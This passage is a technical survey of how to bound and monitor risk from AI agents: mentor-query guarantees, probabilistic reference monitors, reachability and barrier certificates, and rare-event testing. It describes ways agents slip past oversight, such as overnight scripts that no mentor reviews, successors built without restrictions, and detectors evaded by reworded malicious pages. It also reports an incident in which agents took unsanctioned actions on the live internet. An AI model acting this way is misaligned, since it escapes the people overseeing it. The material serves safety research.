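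This condition improves on Cohen and Hutter's bound because it does not include the prior weight of the true environment. However, $L$ has to double for every additional bit of $K(E) + C$. With $L = 999$, the guarantee covers only events for which $K(E) + C$ is below 10 bits, and a program that recognises the deletion of a database would be far longer. For 100 bits, $L$ has to be about $10^{30}$. The bound on the agent's shortfall also grows with the square of $L$. Even with $L = 999$, one mentor and a prior weight of one in a million, the bound is uninformative until the agent has taken more than $10^{23}$ steps.

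The agent also treats all novelty as dangerous, so it would avoid a simple event that takes more skill to cause than its mentors have, even if the event were good. No computer can run the agent, because its prior covers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, but the theorem doesn't cover such an approximation.

### What a language-model agent would need

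The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues depend on how good the mentor is, just as the guarantee of the robot planner KnowNo depends on the person it asks. If the mentor's own actions carry a 0.01% risk of catastrophe at each step, a mentor who controlled all 10,000 steps of a run would have a 63% chance of causing one, and so would an agent with no regret. The mentor must also have the relevant facts. In this model the mentor's answer depends only on the present input, but a reviewer who reads an agent's summary of a thousand earlier steps may approve an action they would have rejected after reading the full record.

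The overseer has to answer before the agent acts. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and asks about a tenth of them needs 100 answers a day, some at night. If nobody is available, the agent can wait, but waiting is safe only if nothing harmful is already under way.

Finding a suitable measure of similarity may be harder than finding a good mentor. Suppose a coding agent asks whether to delete a test database and the mentor agrees. A week later, the agent considers deleting a production database with almost the same name and structure. A measure based on the text might put the two situations 0.01 apart, although the probability of harm has risen from zero to nearly one. Local generalization then requires an $L$ of about 100, and the bound on regret is 100 times weaker than with $L = 1$.

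A measure that included whether anyone could restore the data would separate the two cases. Developers could try to list all such features, but would probably miss some. They could instead use a neural network's internal representation, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the bound would then allow a question at nearly every step. The agent might ask much less often if its situations really differ in only a few ways. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that no such detector exists. They also assume a known class of policies that includes the mentor's, and it is unclear what that class would be for an experienced engineer's judgement.

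Finally, the theorems assume that the agent asks every time the algorithm requires it. A developer can train a language model to ask when it is unsure, but training does not guarantee that it will. A separate program could instead compare each situation with earlier answers and, when a question is needed, hold the action back until the mentor replies. The language model would then replace Hedge in proposing actions. Local generalization would still limit the risk added by each mistake, but no theorem would limit the number of mistakes. If the model disagreed with the mentor at 5% of 10,000 steps, keeping the total added risk below 1% would mean allowing at most 0.002 percentage points per mistake. That would require a very strict similarity threshold, and therefore many questions.

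The check also has to cover everything the agent does. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that their agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it. A coding agent could unintentionally cause the same problem by writing a script that runs overnight. The mentor would approve only the creation of the script, which might then take thousands of actions that no mentor reviews.

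## Risk bounds computed from rules and environment models

A program that holds back an agent's actions can sometimes bound the chance that an action will cause harm before the agent takes it, without asking a mentor. To do this, the program needs either written rules that define a violation or a model that predicts what the action will lead to. Any error in the rules or the model carries over to the bound.

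### Tracking sensitive data through a run

Suppose an employee asks an agent to remove confidential details from one file, combine it with a second file and send the result to a supplier. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes overseeing such runs with a *reference monitor*, a program that intercepts every tool call and works out what state the call would create. If that state breaks the policy, the monitor discards the call and sends feedback so that the agent can try something else.

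An engineer writes the policy in Datalog, a logic language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. The rules label a copied file sensitive if the original was, a merged file sensitive if either source was, and a redacted file sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed.

Earlier monitors of this kind required every fact to be true or false, but they usually have to rely on an imperfect detector to tell whether a file is sensitive. Rounding each detector's output to yes or no can hide a risk. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing a client's secrets and another a 25% chance. With a cutoff of 50%, both count as harmless. Yet the chance that at least one contains secrets is between 45% and 70%, depending on how likely it is that both do. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore apply the rules to the probabilities themselves and use a cutoff only on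 the final result.

In their version of the file example, the first file is sensitive with probability 90%, the second with probability 20%, and redaction fails 10% of the time. The redacted file is then sensitive with probability at most 10%. Merging it with the second file adds at most 20 percentage points, so the chance of a leak is at most 30%. If the three events were independent, the chance would be 27.2%. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop the agent if it used the upper bound, but not if it assumed independence.

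The error rates come from tests on labelled cases, with an upper confidence bound to allow for chance. By the binomial calculation used for alarm thresholds, if a tool handles 59 test files without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 5%. If a policy relies on ten tools, each with its own 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 50%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires at least 104 test files per tool.

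### When two detectors miss the same cases

The monitor's risk bounds hold regardless of how errors overlap. For two errors, it bounds the chance that at least one occurs by the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), and the chance that both occur by the smaller of the two probabilities.

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of sensitive files, and the monitor releases a file only if neither detector flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of sensitive files. If they miss the same files, the figure is 5%. When the overlap is unknown, the bound has to allow for the full 5%, so adding more detectors with the same miss rate does not improve it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If the tool overlooks a name the first time, it will overlook it again.

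The monitor has to find the worst pattern of detector errors for each policy and run, because coinciding errors are not always the worst case. Suppose the agent sends two different sensitive files, each checked by a separate detector that fails 5% of the time, and a leak occurs if either detector fails. The chance of a leak is 5% if the errors coincide, 9.75% if they are independent and 10% if they never occur together.

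An operator who wants the bound to reflect the benefit of the second detector can test the two detectors together. To show with 95% confidence that both detectors miss the same file in at most 0.25% of sensitive files, the operator needs at least 1,197 sensitive test files, with none missed by both. The method also lets the operator assume that two errors are independent, or that they tend to occur together or apart. Such an assumption can lower the bound, but the guarantee then holds only if the assumption is true.

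### Computing the worst case quickly

Finding the exact worst case is an optimisation problem: assign a probability to every combination of facts, consistent with the rules and the known error rates, so that the probability of a violation is as large as possible. With 40 facts there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, too many to handle while an agent waits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 861 numbers for 40 facts. This smaller problem allows every real distribution but also some solutions that match no real distribution, so the computed worst case can be too high but never too low.

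They tested the method on shell commands from the benchmark Intercode-NL2Bash and on recorded agent runs from ATBench. They drew the detectors' probability ranges and the redaction failure rates at random. They left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules so that they could compute the exact worst case for comparison. A run counted as risky if its exact worst case exceeded the limit. The table shows the results on Intercode with a 20% limit.

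| Monitor | Risky runs blocked (security) | Blocks that were justified (usefulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% |
| Random sampling, assuming independence | 60.0% | 100% |
| A cutoff for each detector | 71.6% | 98.6% |

Praline lost some usefulness because it sometimes ran out of time and returned a looser bound. It averaged 1.0 seconds on Intercode and 7.2 on ATBench, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 for the new method. Praline was faster on a third benchmark, about leaks in cryptographic software. Assuming independence can also cause needless blocks. In another Intercode test, the files tended to be sensitive together, which makes merging them less risky. The new method used this information, and 98.2% of its blocks were justified, compared with 60.6% for sampling.

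These scores show that the shortcut reproduces the exact worst case on small problems. They do not measure actual leaks or how many harmless actions a worst-case monitor would block, because a run counts as risky if any possible pattern of errors would make it so. Such a monitor would probably block more harmless actions in longer runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the chance that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with an actual chance of 64% if the files were independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can approach 100% in long runs with many merges, even if every error rate is tiny.

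### Looking several steps ahead

The Datalog monitor checks only the state that the next action would create. To estimate what may happen later, an overseer needs a model of how the agent and its surroundings behave. Few researchers have built one for language-model agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard. It models an agent as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state.

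The survey suggests requirements such as keeping the probability that an agent accesses data before authenticating below 1%. Suppose that at each step before authenticating, an agent authenticates with probability 5%, accesses data with probability 0.02%, and otherwise does neither and continues. The probability that it violates the requirement's ordering is $0.02/(0.02+5)$, or 0.4%. If the per-step probability of access were actually 0.06%, the result would be 1.2% and the agent would fail, so the operator needs enough observations to distinguish a rate of 0.02% from one of 0.06%.

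Models of physical systems can be much more detailed. A *reachable set* contains every state that a system may enter at a given step. If none of the sets for the next $K$ steps includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for $K$ steps. Engineers can compute these sets directly if they know the equations of motion and the largest possible disturbance. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) assume both are known and work backwards from a target to find states from which a vehicle can reach it safely.

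In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict the next state, so they do not need the equations. They use conformal prediction to put an error margin around each prediction, with 1,000 recorded runs to set margins wide enough that a new run stays inside them at every step with probability 90%. Suppose the network predicts that a robot will stay in the middle of a corridor, one metre from either wall, and the margin grows by 5 centimetres per step. The reachable set, which is every position within the margin, touches the walls at step 20, so the method can verify at most 19 steps.

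The researchers then draw $N$ new starting states and count the share $v$ from which every reachable set avoids the unsafe states. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a run leaves its margins and $\delta$ the allowance for an unlucky sample of starting states, their theorem gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; \left(v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

In the experiments, $N$ was 2,000, $\alpha$ was 10% and $\delta$ was 5%. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 82.9%, so the chance of an unsafe run could be as high as 17%. Setting both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 1% would raise the bound to 94.4%, but the margins would be wider and fewer starting states would pass. The theorem also assumes that the margins hold with probability 90% from every starting state, whereas conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states.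 The difference is small if all starting states pass, because a union bound that needs only the average still gives about 82%.

Ma and colleagues also use the margins during training, so that the controller learns to behave in ways they can verify. They compared their method with five other training methods on seven simulated tasks, including driving in a lane and flying a drone around obstacles. When balancing a pole on a cart, no other controller had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while theirs kept one for at least 50 (2.5 seconds). Two competing controllers had long guarantees in drone tests, but only because they had learned to keep the drone almost still. In a running task, two others earned more reward than theirs but were less safe.

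### Barrier certificates

A reachable-set calculation covers a fixed number of steps, whereas a *barrier certificate* can bound the risk over an unlimited run. It is a function $B$ of the state $x$ that meets three conditions:

$$B(x) \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad B(x) \ge 1 \text{ if } x \text{ is unsafe}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B(\text{next state}) \mid x] \le B(x) \text{ if } x \text{ is safe}.$$

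Given the history so far, the expected value of $B$ at the next step is then no greater than its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the system ever enters an unsafe state is at most $B(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a system has one coordinate $x$ and is safe while $x$ is between −1 and 1. At each step, $x$ is multiplied by $1-x^2$ and by a random number drawn uniformly between −1 and 2. The square of that random number averages 1, so the expected next value of $B(x) = x^2$ is $x^2(1-x^2)^2$, which is never above $x^2$. A system that starts at 0.2 therefore has at most a 4% chance of ever becoming unsafe. The true chance is zero, because no single step can take the system beyond 0.77, so a valid certificate can still give a loose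 bound.

For complicated systems, developers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. The third condition may then fail in states that the training data did not cover, or stop holding when conditions change. Cao and colleagues test it during operation by betting that $B$ will rise:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le \frac{1}{B(x_t)}.$$

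The wealth $M$ starts at 1, and raising an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$ again limits the chance of a false alarm in a run to $\alpha$. The test needs no calibration set or model of the system.

Always making the largest allowed bet keeps the wealth equal to the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value. This strategy can waste evidence. If $B$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4, the wealth ends at only 2, whereas betting only during the climb could multiply it by up to 20, enough for an alarm at a 5% limit. Cao and colleagues therefore bet only when recent changes in $B$ add up to a rise, giving older changes less weight.

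### What the runtime test detects

In simulations with a 5% limit on false alarms, two systems with valid certificates had false alarm rates of at most 0.9% from any of 1,000 starting states. For two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% and 79% of starting states. When the test always made the largest bet, those shares were 18% and 24%.

An alarm is evidence against the certificate and doesn't necessarily mean that harm is near. In one of the systems with an invalid certificate, the researchers added a disturbance after 100 steps. With a threshold that required more evidence early on, the test raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although no run left the safe region. In the other system, the certificate was wrong from the start, but the evidence took about 300 of the 400 steps to reach the threshold. Stopping at the alarm reduced the share of runs that became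 unsafe from 42.9% to 22.7%. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the certificate is valid, because the test uses only the states that the run visits.

Cao and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With alarms set to lock its joints, the arm left in 19. In the runs without intervention where an alarm came before the exit, the median warning time was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Some faults pushed the arm out within two seconds, before the test had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

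There were no alarms in 30 runs without faults. But the researchers had lowered the alarm threshold early in the run to react sooner, which raises the proved limit on false alarms from 10% to 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 of the 180 faulty runs, compared with 19 with the lowered threshold. Stopping the arm did not help it finish its task, which it completed in 10 of the faulty runs with the stop and 12 without it.

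### Robots and agents on the open internet

These methods suit robots because engineers can often supply the inputs. They can define unsafe states as a range of positions or angles, such as a pole tilted by more than 0.2 radians. They can record a thousand runs of a few seconds each under nearly the same conditions, and the laws of motion don't change over time. The hardest input to supply may be the present state, which Ma and colleagues assume the controller observes perfectly. The robot in Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy's experiment, for example, could not see whether its opaque bottle was full.

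For an agent on the open internet, a full description of the state would include the contents of websites, other people's accounts and what those people will do next. A developer can't record a thousand runs from the same distribution if the sites keep changing. A Markov chain with a few states avoids this problem by leaving out most of the detail, but it may omit what matters most, such as a hidden instruction in a page that the agent read 50 steps earlier.

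The Datalog monitor needs less information, only a model of how each tool handles data. This is easy to write for a command that copies a file. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to write models by hand for some commands that launch other commands, and they note that nobody can model in advance the scripts that agents write as they work. Treating the output of every unknown script as sensitive would keep the bound valid, but the monitor would probably block much of a coding agent's ordinary work.

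Detector error rates are also harder to establish when someone is trying to cause errors. The writer of a malicious web page can reword it until a detector misses it. A detector with a measured miss rate of 5% on ordinary files could then miss that page nearly every time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence tool failures, either because the detectors receive only trusted inputs or because they resist manipulation. An agent that reads arbitrary websites receives untrusted inputs, and its detectors' resistance to manipulation would need a separate proof.

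Finally, each bound covers only the harms that someone has written down. A robot arm can stay inside its workspace and still break a glass, and an agent that never leaks a sensitive file can still delete the backups. The main dangers are easier to list for a machine with one job than for an agent that can send messages, spend money and run code. Restricting an agent to trusted files and a fixed set of simple commands makes its dangers easier to list.

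## How much evidence rare harms require

If no written rule or environment model covers a harm, an operator has to run the agent and count how often the harm occurs. An audit detects common violations within a few hundred checks. If a harm must almost never happen, most tests will find nothing, and the operator has to decide how strongly that result supports the conclusion that the harm is rare enough.

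### The rule of three

Suppose an agent commits a violation in a share $p$ of its runs, independently from run to run. The chance that $n$ test runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, the operator can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 .$$

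For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$, so the upper limit is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1% per run, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. The same calculation showed that an alarm threshold needs 59 acceptable runs for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%.

An agent that violates its rules in 0.1% of runs does so in ten of every 10,000 runs on average. The table shows what each limit allows if the true rate equals that limit.

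| Clean test runs | 95% upper limit per run | Average violations in 10,000 runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

To keep the chance of any violation in 10,000 deployed runs below 5%, the operator needs about 584,000 clean test runs. That is about 58 test runs for every deployed run, and the ratio is the same for a deployment of any size.

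A single violation during the test raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, or 0.16% for 3,000 runs. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation, so a developer who keeps testing new versions until one passes can't claim the 0.1% limit for that version.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit would run for over 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of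 the rate.

Multiplying the failure rates of several combined safeguards is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined this calculation for three separately written programs that vote on every output. If each program fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence for very rare failures either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, which is far more often than independence implies. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

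The same difficulty arises when a monitor watches an agent. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action in 0.1% of runs and the monitor misses 0.1% of harmful actions, so one run in a million goes wrong. To verify the monitor's miss rate on harmful actions this agent actually proposes, the operator needs about 3,000 of them, and the monitor must catch them all. Collecting that many takes about 3 million runs. Invented examples are quicker to produce, but they may be easier to catch.

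Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system with a clean record is likely to keep it. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the next $m$ hours are clean after $n$ clean hours is

$$\frac{n}{n+m} .$$

If we count runs instead of hours, 3,000 clean runs give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean and a 23% chance that the next 10,000 will.

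An observer with a strong prior opinion can reach stronger conclusions, but the test then adds very little. Suppose an engineer believes before testing that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. Under one of the priors that Littlewood and Strigini's formula allows, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure raise that figure to 1,001,000 hours. Past success with the same development method is a weak basis for such confidence. If all ten earlier products met the standard, and the observer had no prior opinion about the method, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

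Repairing the system after each failure helps less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If developers retrain an agent after a violation, they have to restart the count of clean runs unless they can justify keeping some of the old evidence.

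Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message of their earlier work still held, although they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts could shift to whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are trustworthy. When the system is an agent, that program may be a language-model judge. If the judge misses 70% of violations at random, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of only 0.33% on the violation rate.

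### Why long runs make testing harder

Whether a test is feasible depends on how long each trial takes. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could test a system against the aviation standard in 16 days if it received one input a month and each trial took a tenth of a second. However, they expected slower systems to need longer trials. Agents that work on long tasks also need long trials. If each run takes 12 hours, 3,000 runs take 15 days on 100 copies of the agent, but 3 million runs take about four years on 1,000 copies. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Someone also has to judge the runs, which would take 1.5 million hours for 3 million runs at half an hour each.

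The steps of one run share a task, a history and any earlier mistakes, so they can't be counted as independent trials. If they were independent, 30 clean runs of 100 steps would provide 3,000 clean trials, and the rule of three would give a limit of 0.1% on the violation rate per step. But suppose the agent misunderstands its task in 5% of runs and then commits a violation at every step of those runs. Its violation rate per step is 5%, fifty times that limit, yet there is a 21% chance that all 30 runs are clean. The test contains 30 independent trials, which support a limit of 9.5% on the share of runs with a violation. The same limit applies to the average share of steps with a violation, because that can't exceed the share of runs with one, but the test doesn't support a tighter limit.

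The betting argument from earlier sections doesn't require independent steps, but it proves less. A gambler bets everything on each step being clean, at odds that would be fair if the chance of a violation were 0.1%. Each clean step multiplies his wealth by $1/0.999$, so after about 3,000 clean steps he has 20 times what he started with. By Ville's inequality, this is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the chance of a violation, given all earlier steps, was at least 0.1% at every step. The chance could still have been much higher at some steps.

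### Ten runs out of 122

A recent case shows how much a moderate number of long runs can establish. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent draws from one distribution, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be about 4% to 15%. A rate at the lower end would produce 10 or more affected runs 2.5% of the time, and a rate at the upper end would produce 10 or fewer equally often.

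The interval applies only to the conditions of this test. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. The public cannot use the models in this configuration, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

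The rate also differed by model. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 were affected, which gives an interval of 10% to 36%. One of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was affected, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 15%. None of the 44 runs with the other five models was affected. By the rule of three, that supports an upper limit of about 7% for the five as a group, and a higher one for each model separately.

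Even separate runs are probably not independent. AISI found that the incidents clustered, mostly in one agent's sustained activity, and that some runs influenced later ones. The 122 runs therefore probably contain less information than 122 independent trials, and the interval should be wider, though the totals alone don't show by how much.

The test found this behaviour because it was common. If the true rate had been 0.1%, there would have been an 89% chance that all 122 runs were clean, and that clean record would have supported an upper limit on the rate no lower than 2.4%.

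### Extrapolating from near misses

Some researchers try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test by measuring how close the model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance $p$ that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a probability of 0.1% even if the first answer is harmless. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score higher than $\psi$. The method assumes that among the highest scores

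$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

which is a straight line. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. A line through these two points predicts that one query in 10,000 has at least 0.56%, one in 100,000 has at least 2.1%, and one in a million has at least 5.4%.

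Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated queries about 19 dangerous substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

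They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and other misaligned options in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the evaluation had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The forecast assumes that the straight line continues where there are no data. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the highest values from many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how regularly language models' errors shrink during training. A good fit up to one query in 1,000 doesn't prove that the line continues to one in a million. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the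 evaluations, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require billions of queries.

The method also needs an evaluation set that includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation with a million prompts would probably not include it, while a deployment with ten billion would include it about a hundred times. If scores on ordinary prompts reveal little about scores on these rare ones, no way of drawing the line can help. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

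One proposal is to train the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line. In a game where a language model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. For an agent crossing a grid with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward did about as well. The training repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. It can therefore directly correct only for the kinds of rare input that the developers already have, and any benefit for other kinds has to come from generalisation.

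*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable predictions of worst-case risk on unseen queries. The experiment used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, 30% of them for evaluation and 70% for the simulated deployment. If the split was random, almost every unseen query had a paraphrase in the evaluation set, which made its risk easier to predict than that of a new kind of query.

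Another approach uses deliberate sampling instead of the straight line. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, and generate new prompts near them whose responses are at least as severe. They repeat this until they reach the target severity. If one prompt in ten passes at each of five stages, the estimated probability is one in 100,000, although each stage needs far fewer prompts than that. They tested the method on excessively long and repetitive outputs, with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually, because it can't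 search step by step for a harm that occurs without near misses.

Measuring a near miss can require many runs of an agent. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query when they could not compute the probability directly. If each sample is a whole run, sampling 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs. A task with a 0.1% chance of a violation per run would still show none in its 100 runs about 90% of the time. The result is a forecast and lacks the proven error limit that the rule of three gives for independent runs.

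A finite test does not bound behaviour that changes after the test, so a lasting guarantee needs continued observation or enforced limits.
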